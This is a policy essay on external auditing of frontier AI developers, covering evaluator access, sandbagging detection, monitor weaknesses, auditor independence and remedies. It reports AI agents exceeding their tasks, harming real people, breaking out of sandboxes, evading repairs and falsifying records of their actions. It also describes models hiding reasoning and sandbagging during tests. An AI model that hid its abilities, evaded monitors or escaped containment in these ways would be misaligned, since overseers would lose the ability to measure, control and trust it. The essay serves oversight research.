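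White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit the user's politics. An auditor with only black-box access can do no more than collect examples in which it does not, while one with white-box access can look inside the model for any trace of the user's politics. If there is none, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to them.

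Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit because it shows how a system behaves, works for any type of model and exposes less than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs more access, so their view is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues. Research since 2024 has strengthened the case for deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which testers who manipulated a model's internals found dangerous abilities that questioning the model had not revealed.

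The European Union's code of practice requires developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define this in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a large jump in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result. The code is clearer about time, with at least 20 working days considered appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Allowing more time for a remote test takes some of the developer's staff hours and may delay the release, but it reveals few extra secrets, so it may be the safest way to improve access.

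### Testing whether a model is hiding an ability

If a new model fails nearly all of a set of hacking exercises, it may be bad at hacking, or it may be sandbagging (hiding an ability during a test).

When a model does poorly on a test, an evaluator with access only to the public product cannot tell whether the model was unable to do the task or its safeguards stopped it. Testing a private version without safeguards mostly settles that question, but poor results could still come from badly written prompts, too few attempts or sandbagging.

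The model's written reasoning might show it planning to fail. METR relied partly on such reasoning in 2025 when it judged that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. This evidence has since weakened. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing might also plan to fail without writing that down.

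AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, based on two measures they call imperfect. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's description of monitoring its Gemini 4 Argon model as "more challenging compared to past models". The paper proposes that developers regularly publish a few indicators of how informative the reasoning still is, which would help an evaluator decide how far to trust a transcript in which nothing looks wrong.

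Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested what access to a model's internals adds. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the request contained a password. It also gave models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A second team had to find the two sandbagging models without knowing the password or how the first team had trained them.

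In the first round, the second team had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. The transcripts were little help because the first team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.

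The internal evidence was better but hard to interpret. The team used probes, which are statistical tools, to look for patterns of internal activity associated with deception. The probes gave strong warnings about the sandbagging model the team missed. But they also reacted to double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

In the second round, the team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained each model on a single correct answer from a test, which was enough to bring out the full ability of the sandbagging model it had missed. Later analysis showed that this method would have worked on the other sandbagging model too, but that model underperformed only on hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time to try the method on them. Fine-tuning on other subjects did not reveal the model's hacking skill. The method also raised the science score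 of a model that was not sandbagging by ten percentage points, so the team continued to suspect it. Two of the team's five final judgements were correct.

Fine-tuning was therefore a good way to find out what a model could do, but a poor test of whether it had been hiding anything. Knowing what a model can do may be enough to decide whether to release it, because a model that hacks well after seeing one example is dangerous whatever the reason for its earlier failures. However, the experiment covered too few models to give a reliable error rate, and an ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than one a model has learned to hide by itself.

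Training records could supply some of what the second team lacked. If a version of the model saved halfway through training could hack and the final version could not, the evaluator would have good reason to investigate. The developer's staff might then explain that they had tried to remove the skill, and the evaluator could check whether it was gone or only suppressed.

With all of this access, an evaluator could be fairly confident about how well the model performs on the kinds of exercise tested, but could not rule out a hidden ability that nobody thought to test. Deeper access may also reveal less in future. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded in *Loss of Oversight*, based on 25 expert interviews, that the evidence evaluators now rely on, including evidence from models' internals, will probably erode unless developers act to preserve it.

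### What developers stand to lose

Developers compete partly through secret training methods. An evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities can sometimes work out its size and parts of its design. Evaluators working in a developer's office may overhear conversations about unrelated projects, and those who work with several developers could accidentally pass know-how from one to another.

Remote evaluators also need passwords or digital keys, which might be stolen. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments that stolen credentials are among the most common ways attackers enter an organisation, and that a leaked key can keep working for months. An intruder with an evaluator's deep access might copy the model's weights, remove safety controls or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

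Outsiders can also lose control of a model they are testing. AISI disclosed in August 2026 that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, before resuming most of the work around the end of September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had similar accidents in their own tests, so the episode is a reason for everyone to contain agents better but only a weak argument for keeping outsiders away.

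An outsider's findings can also end up in court. After a data breach, Capital One hired a security consultant to report on how the intruder got in. Customers sued, and a US federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report. Capital One had argued that the report was confidential legal work, but the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without the threat of a lawsuit. A developer would probably find it at least as hard to protect a routine safety assessment, since it isn't written to prepare for a lawsuit.

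Charnock and colleagues cite the case as a reason developers may hesitate to share board minutes, incident reports and unredacted assessments. A contract can require evaluators to warn the developer when someone demands their records, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. The worry about disclosure in court deserves less sympathy than the fear of theft, because people harmed by an AI system have a fair claim to evidence of carelessness. But while assessments remain voluntary, a developer can avoid the risk of creating evidence against itself by refusing them.

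### What bank and nuclear inspectors do

Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have long worked with valuable secrets. Before the European Central Bank inspects a bank, it sets the scope and timetable. The bank must provide secured, lockable offices with a workstation for each inspector. Inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems, and outside team members sign individual confidentiality agreements.

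The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under rules dating from 1972, its inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" in facilities that the country has declared, and the country's officials may accompany them. Each inspector also needs the country's consent, partly to protect its industrial secrets.

A developer could have evaluators work on company laptops, with accounts that give access only to the systems they need and expire on a set date. It could also log what they do, check their backgrounds and screen any material before it leaves the building. Patent lawyers already use an especially strict version of these controls, in which experts read an opponent's source code on a secured computer and cannot take copies away.

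A cooling-off period would also stop evaluators from joining a competitor until their knowledge was less valuable. American rules for senior bank examiners are an inexact precedent. Examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined, which deters them from favouring a future employer but does not protect the bank's secrets from its competitors. A developer's own staff can often move straight to a competitor, and Casper and colleagues point out that developers regularly recruit one another's researchers. An evaluator under a strict contract could therefore be less of a risk than an ordinary employee.

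Read-only access, however, would be too limited for some AI assessments. During its March 2026 visit to Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misidentify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Finding such flaws requires making changes to the system, but experiments on live monitors can set off false alarms or interrupt real work.

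Restricting inspectors to agreed places protects unrelated secrets, but inspectors then depend on the developer to declare everything that matters.

Developers can also offer deep access remotely without handing over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe a research interface that runs the evaluator's analysis on the developer's servers. An evaluator could design a test on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. But some results would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes over which requests are safe. Charnock and colleagues report that cryptographic tools for this purpose are still too inefficient for reliable large-scale use.

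### What working on site leaves unresolved

On-site access resolves much of the conflict between deep access and security, because evaluators do not need to reach sensitive systems over the internet and the weights can stay on the developer's servers. It also makes trade secrets harder to steal, although evaluators will still remember what they saw. It offers little protection against a court order. Being on site also does not guarantee deep access, since the investigators who visited OpenAI still could not query the main model involved in the attack.

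The conflict between keeping evidence secret and convincing the public is harder to resolve. European Central Bank inspectors report to an authority that can order a bank to change, so their evidence can have consequences even if it stays secret. METR cannot order Anthropic to change, so much of METR's influence depends on persuading readers who cannot see most of its best evidence.

If strict security means that evaluators cannot keep copies and company lawyers review their notes, they may have little to support a finding that the developer later disputes. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine an assessment's independence, or at least its credibility.

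Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary while giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. They would let only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, and use AI to summarise information too sensitive to share directly. More people could then act on the evidence, but the public still could not check it.

An independent custodian could also hold a sealed copy of the evidence for a regulator or a second evaluator to check later. Charnock and colleagues list this kind of arrangement for evaluators' notes as a way to prevent leaks, but it could also preserve evidence. The drawback for the developer is that a court might order the custodian to open the sealed copy.

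## Whether auditors chosen or paid by developers can be independent

When the evidence stays secret, readers have to trust the auditor, and an auditor that a company can drop gains by being lenient. Nobody has to offer a bribe. The auditor only has to expect that an unwelcome report will make the company less likely to invite it back. It then has a reason to be lenient whenever

p × V > q × L,

where p is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client, V is the value of the client's future business, q is the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and L is what the auditor would lose as a result.

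Suppose an auditor expects to earn $5 million from a developer over the next few years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work by 30 percentage points. The harsh report costs the auditor $1.5 million on average. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, the penalty would have to exceed $30 million to outweigh that loss.

Auditors can depend on a developer for money, access or their careers, and removing one kind of dependence leaves the others in place. An evaluator that charges nothing still needs the developer to give it access for the next evaluation, and its staff may hope to work for the developer one day.

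### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they examine. They worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an Indian state that since 1996 had required its dirtier factories to hire private pollution auditors.

The old rules barred an audit firm from examining the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

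The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- **Random assignment.** Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had picked by lot.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
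- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of those plants to compare auditors' honesty under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but according to the back-checks, 59% did. For nearly three-quarters of the plants, auditors reported readings just below the limit, which would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits, compared with about 5% under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from attracting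 more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the analysis caps the top 1% of readings.

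Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator kept its severe penalties mainly for extreme violations, so an honest report was a serious risk only for the worst polluters. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% when pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

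Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### What carries over to AI

In the experiment, term limits and the threat of losing a licence achieved little when nobody checked the auditors' work. This is its most useful lesson for AI, because bills that let developers pick their verifiers rely heavily on the same threat.

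The effect would probably not be the same size in AI auditing. A second engineer can repeat a pollution reading ten days later and get a comparable number, but much of an AI auditor's conclusion is judgement. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret the same evidence about AI research. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, each able to audit a factory in about three days of visits. Few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and they need weeks to learn its systems. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity.

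AI evaluators may also be dishonest in a different way from Gujarat's auditors, who made up numbers. An evaluator with a reputation to protect is more likely to soften a sentence or agree not to ask a question, and a back-check would rarely catch either.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and many charge the borrowers they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose, as the inequality above predicts when V rises.

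In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the credit rating agencies to require payment upfront. Borrowers could then no longer see a rating before deciding whether to pay for it, but they could still use a different agency next time.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit corporation to supervise the auditors of American public companies. It decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricts what other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit, so they have less to lose by upsetting a client. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

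Supervision therefore made leniency riskier for auditors, but companies still chose and paid them. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. A supervisor's power to punish auditors also doesn't guarantee better audits. Gujarat's regulator had that power but gave auditors' reports only a cursory review.

### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

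METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from developers for its assessments. It also declines donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It relies on other donors, and its *Updates* report about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026.

METR does accept free use of developers' models. During the OpenAI investigation it used about $400,000 worth, which is less than 1% of those commitments and seems unlikely to have made the report more favorable to OpenAI. The free use gave OpenAI a different kind of influence, because the investigators needed AI to get through the transcripts. According to METR, OpenAI raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of words) a minute and removed safety filters that had interfered with the analysis. A less helpful company could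 have refused both requests and left much of the evidence unread.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage runs, has a similar policy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free model use from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In summer 2026 AVERI tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in a sealed computing environment so that Google could not see the questions. AVERI did not charge for the work, but it gave its results to Google in confidence, and the public never saw a safety score.

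An evaluator funded by donors who are worried about AI could gain by sounding alarmed, just as one funded by developers could gain by sounding calm. Having many donors with different views would reduce this risk, but donations may not be enough to pay for regular audits of a whole industry.

### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

Evaluators' terms have improved since METR first tested frontier models. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the organisation wrote that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as auditing. It had signed nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

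By contrast, METR published a long and often unflattering account of the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI kept a good deal of control over it:

- OpenAI chose the dates and asked for one of the seven agreed questions itself, on whether the hacking exercises had contributed to the agents' behaviour.
- It could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms.
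- It allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had more than 100, so METR had to paraphrase some of them for the public.
- It commented on drafts, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response, as well as making corrections.

METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The limits on scope mattered more. On 28 July, the day before it agreed the seven questions with OpenAI, METR had published an outline of what outsiders should investigate after such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the central questions were what motives drove the misbehaviour and how those motives arose from a model's training and use. The agreement with OpenAI excluded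 the question about training, and also whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

METR knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and it wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. No fee was involved, so this is a clear example of an evaluator depending on a company for access.

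Critics concluded that the investigation was not independent. OpenAI could remove material it disliked and could decline to invite anyone next time. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who wrote that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can work with groups such as METR and demand documents and testimony. In a letter to OpenAI published by Capitol Releases (2026), a senator accused the company of limiting independent accountability and asked whether it had withheld information from the investigators.

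METR anticipates some of this criticism in its report. It stands by its conclusions on the seven questions despite the trade-offs, and describes OpenAI as very forthcoming in answering questions and sharing extra data.

The critics are right about the terms, but the report is evidence that METR would publish damaging facts, including that some agents had falsified records of their actions. The pressure is more likely to have affected the wording and how hard METR pushed for a wider scope. Readers cannot tell how much, because METR did not say which judgement calls it meant.

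OpenAI continued to work with METR after the August report. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. This could mean that OpenAI tolerates criticism, or that the report was mild enough that METR kept its access.

### Auditors' careers

Many of the people best qualified to audit a frontier developer have worked for one or could easily do so. Brundage, for example, led research teams at OpenAI before starting AVERI. Such experience helps an auditor know where to look, but it can also come with old friendships or hopes of a future job.

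California's AB 1405 deals with part of this problem. A June 2026 version, summarised by CalMatters, barred auditors from negotiating for or accepting a job with a company while auditing it. It also banned audits by anyone whose interests or relationships could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The state could investigate violations and remove an auditor from its register. An earlier version, described by BillTrack50, barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after an audit.

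These rules will take time to have any effect, because the state has until 1 January 2029 to set up the register (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). They will also apply only to assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). A voluntary test of how well a model can hack would probably not be covered.

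### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | No single developer controls the auditor's fee | Developers may still choose the auditor, and the industry may underfund the pool |
| Random or public assignment | A reputation for leniency no longer wins clients | Someone has to decide which auditors are competent |
| Fixed terms | A developer cannot dismiss an auditor after a bad finding | The auditor may want another term, or work from other developers |
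| An auditor of auditors | Leniency is more likely to come to light | The supervisor needs expertise and access of its own |
| Limits on redaction | Developers cannot remove findings merely because they are embarrassing | Auditors may soften a report before anyone redacts it |

Duflo and colleagues argue that changes to how auditors are paid, assigned and checked work best together. If a central pool pays the auditors but companies still choose them, companies can shop for a lenient one. If officials assign auditors but the fee is too low, they cannot afford to do the work. If the fee is generous but nobody checks the results, auditors can keep the extra money and report whatever the company wants.

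According to MINT Research, Brundage has suggested two ways to pay for AI audits on a large scale: pooled industry funding, and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. The second seems more important, because a developer that must accept an assigned auditor and pay a set fee has little financial influence, even if it pays the auditor directly. Brundage, who sees financial auditing as a warning, is most confident that the industry should choose an explicit policy soon, before it drifts into relying on developers' money and weak standards.

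Gujarat's lottery would need changes for AI, because evaluators have different skills and a lottery might send hacking experts to examine a biology filter. A public body, such as the state under California's proposed ASSURE Act, could list qualified teams for each subject and choose among them at random. Choosing at random would also make it harder for politicians to favour a friendly team.

Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's books, and the same reasoning applies to a developer's systems. One non-renewable term of several years would leave the auditor little reason to please its current client. But only a few companies develop frontier models, and each can see how an auditor treated the others, so the auditor may still want to please its client to win work from the rest.

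A supervisor of AI auditors could adapt the back-checks by having a second team rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model, or search the same logs again. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the supervisor could arrange for a few employees to hide harmless but suspicious activity in an agent's logs. If the auditor failed to report it, the supervisor would learn that the auditor was careless or too lenient without waiting for a real accident.

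Limits on redaction would be the easiest remedy to adopt now because they need only a better contract. A developer could agree in advance to redact only certain kinds of information, such as training methods and security details, and to let a neutral person settle disputes.

None of these remedies fully removes an auditor's dependence on developers for access as long as developers can refuse an audit. An auditor assigned by officials, with a guaranteed fee and term, still learns little if the company can withhold its records. Ending this dependence requires a legal right to the evidence, like the one that Arnold and Llerena's proposed federal investigators would have.

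### The same problem inside the company

Internal auditors face all of these pressures more strongly. Their employer pays their salaries, controls what they can see and decides whether to promote them, and they have no other clients if the relationship breaks down. Reporting to the board gives them some protection from executives, but directors also want the company to succeed.

Research on credit ratings offers some encouragement. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (investments built from bundles of loans). Within the agency, a surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An AI developer could create a similar separation by giving the executives responsible for releasing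 models no say over its internal auditors' pay or promotion.

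## Whether outside findings change what developers do

Even a fully independent auditor reduces risk only if someone acts on what it finds. Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer's monitors miss some of its internal agents. The auditor has to be free to tell the right people, but its contract may let the developer keep the finding secret. The developer's managers have to accept that the gap is serious and assign engineers to fix it. Someone also has to test the monitors again later, because the fix may fail or a later change may undo it.

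In one older case from outside frontier AI, companies improved their products within months of a public audit. In another, a law required audits, but few employers published any.

### Face-analysis products before and after a public audit

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The photographs showed members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

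*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. In the table, the gap is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
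| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft did so after 189 days, and Megvii after 190. The biggest improvements were for darker-skinned women, whose error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's product still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

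The comparison between named and unnamed companies is weak because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, so the audit affected it too. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, which is better evidence that it mattered.

The improvement may also have been narrow. In 2019, the US government tested 189 face-recognition programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the program.

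Retesting by outsiders was still useful. IBM reported that the new version of its product misclassified 3.5% of darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling the technology to police, in Amazon's case for at least a year. Campaigners had cited the first audit when they called for such limits, but the protests probably influenced the timing more than the audit did.

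### New York City's compulsory hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023, covers employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Every year, they must hire an independent auditor to check the software for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the software.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. By a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to reach any minimum ratio.

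For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

It is impossible to tell how many of the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, for example if the employer gives the software's score more weight than anything else. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets this condition, so two companies could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Some of the 391 may have used no such software. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot distinguish a violation from an exemption, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

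Employers also had a financial reason not to publish audits that showed bias. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a full year, but publishing such an audit could lead to a more expensive discrimination lawsuit. An employer that disliked its audit result could keep it private, which may be one reason why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The city's enforcement was weak too. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed it up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. Timko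 and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The law had some effect. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers that avoided the software even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fairly those employers' human recruiters treated them.

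Timko and Schmidt report that the city has since fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. But it refused to look for violations that no one had complained about, to study why so few people complained, or to investigate all the possible violations the comptroller had found. No follow-up review has yet shown whether the city has followed the recommendations it accepted.

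The face-analysis researchers could test the products themselves, compare the companies by name and repeat the test. In New York, outsiders saw an audit only if the employer decided it needed one and published the audit. Developers' internal systems are more like the New York case, because outsiders cannot test them without permission. Illinois avoids one of New York's mistakes by using annual revenue to decide which frontier developers need an audit, because a company would find it much harder to dispute its revenue than to dispute how much a manager relies on a score.

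### How developers have answered outside advice

The most detailed public record of a frontier developer responding to recommendations concerns gpt-oss, the model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group about how OpenAI had tested what criminals could do with the model. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR counts eight as implemented and one urgent recommendation as partly addressed, which probably explains the difference.

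Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version of a biology test that had overstated models' abilities. It also added biology training data more similar to that test, to better estimate how dangerous the model could become. OpenAI says outside feedback changed its final procedure and that it explained why it rejected other advice. By METR's count, the company adopted five of seven suggestions for drawing out the model's full ability, but only two of six for additional tests and checks.

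METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding when a model has High capability, the level at which the company requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI did not fully meet this request. It said it had set thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but would not reveal them or explain how it chose them. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the danger, but it did not know what result would have counted as too dangerous.

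The terms of the review also limited what it could change. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and removed a comparison with an unpublished draft at the company's request. The number of recommendations OpenAI adopted is good evidence that it would improve its tests on outside advice, but little evidence of whether it would have cancelled the release.

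The public record is thinner for METR's March 2026 test of Anthropic's monitoring. According to METR (2026), Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses by the time METR described the test, but there is no public list of the ones that remained. Publishing such a list could help an attacker, but without one, readers cannot tell whether a serious weakness is still unfixed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR planned a second round of stress tests within months, which could show whether the repairs had lasted.

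The UK's AISI is better placed to check fixes to OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work began in May 2025, and OpenAI describes it as continuous and not tied to a particular launch. Testers can report a weakness, wait for the fix and attack the new version.

There is no public record of any of these reviews delaying or cancelling a release. Developers themselves decided to hold back Mythos Preview, cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and pause Anthropic's new releases. Outsiders may have influenced those decisions in private, but there is no public evidence that they did.

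Charnock and colleagues propose creating that evidence through regular reporting. Evaluators would list their unresolved recommendations in each public report, and developers would periodically report their progress on the ones they had accepted. The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to systematically log misbehaviour by their agents. These records would show which warnings led to fixes and how long the fixes took.

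### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face led to bigger changes than any of these reviews. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company:

- quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible for the attack;
- paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold;
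- began building more isolated sandboxes and put tighter limits on internet access;
- required monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations;
- expanded training that rewards models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is impossible.

OpenAI also changed how staff should respond to the most severe alerts. In June, staff let the tests continue, but they are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This may be the most useful change, because tired staff no longer have to be sure of the danger before they stop an experiment. However, the rule still depends on people following it, and OpenAI had not finished building a system to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

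OpenAI's new repairs may not work, because its earlier ones did not hold. After its server failed in early July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new research tasks and blocked the weak points it had found, but agents got round these repairs within about a day of the tests resuming. Staff had fixed particular faults without making sure that agents could not do the same thing another way.

These changes followed harm to another company, so they do not show that OpenAI would have done as much in response to an evaluator's warning. In October, METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which suggests that the work was unfinished. Their findings are the best outside evidence so far about that part of the repair.

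OpenAI's disclosure also changed what Anthropic did. After discovering its own models' break-ins, Anthropic added controls before resuming its evaluations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. If a model aggressively probes a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, a new detector blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found several misconfigured sandboxes that its models had exploited, though no evaluator had told it to look for these or for the break-ins.

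### Ways to make a developer act

An evaluator whose warning has no effect can try to pressure the developer in several ways, but all of them are slower than a decision by the developer itself.

| Lever | What it can achieve | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Cost the company customers, staff or public trust | Days to months | Outsiders must be free to publish |
| Escalation to the board | Let directors overrule executives | Days, if directors meet promptly | Directors also want the company to succeed |
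| Escalation to government | Bring in officials with legal powers | Hours to months | Some officials can only give advice |
| Loss of certification | Remove a commercial or legal advantage | Probably weeks or months | It costs little if the company can do without the certificate |
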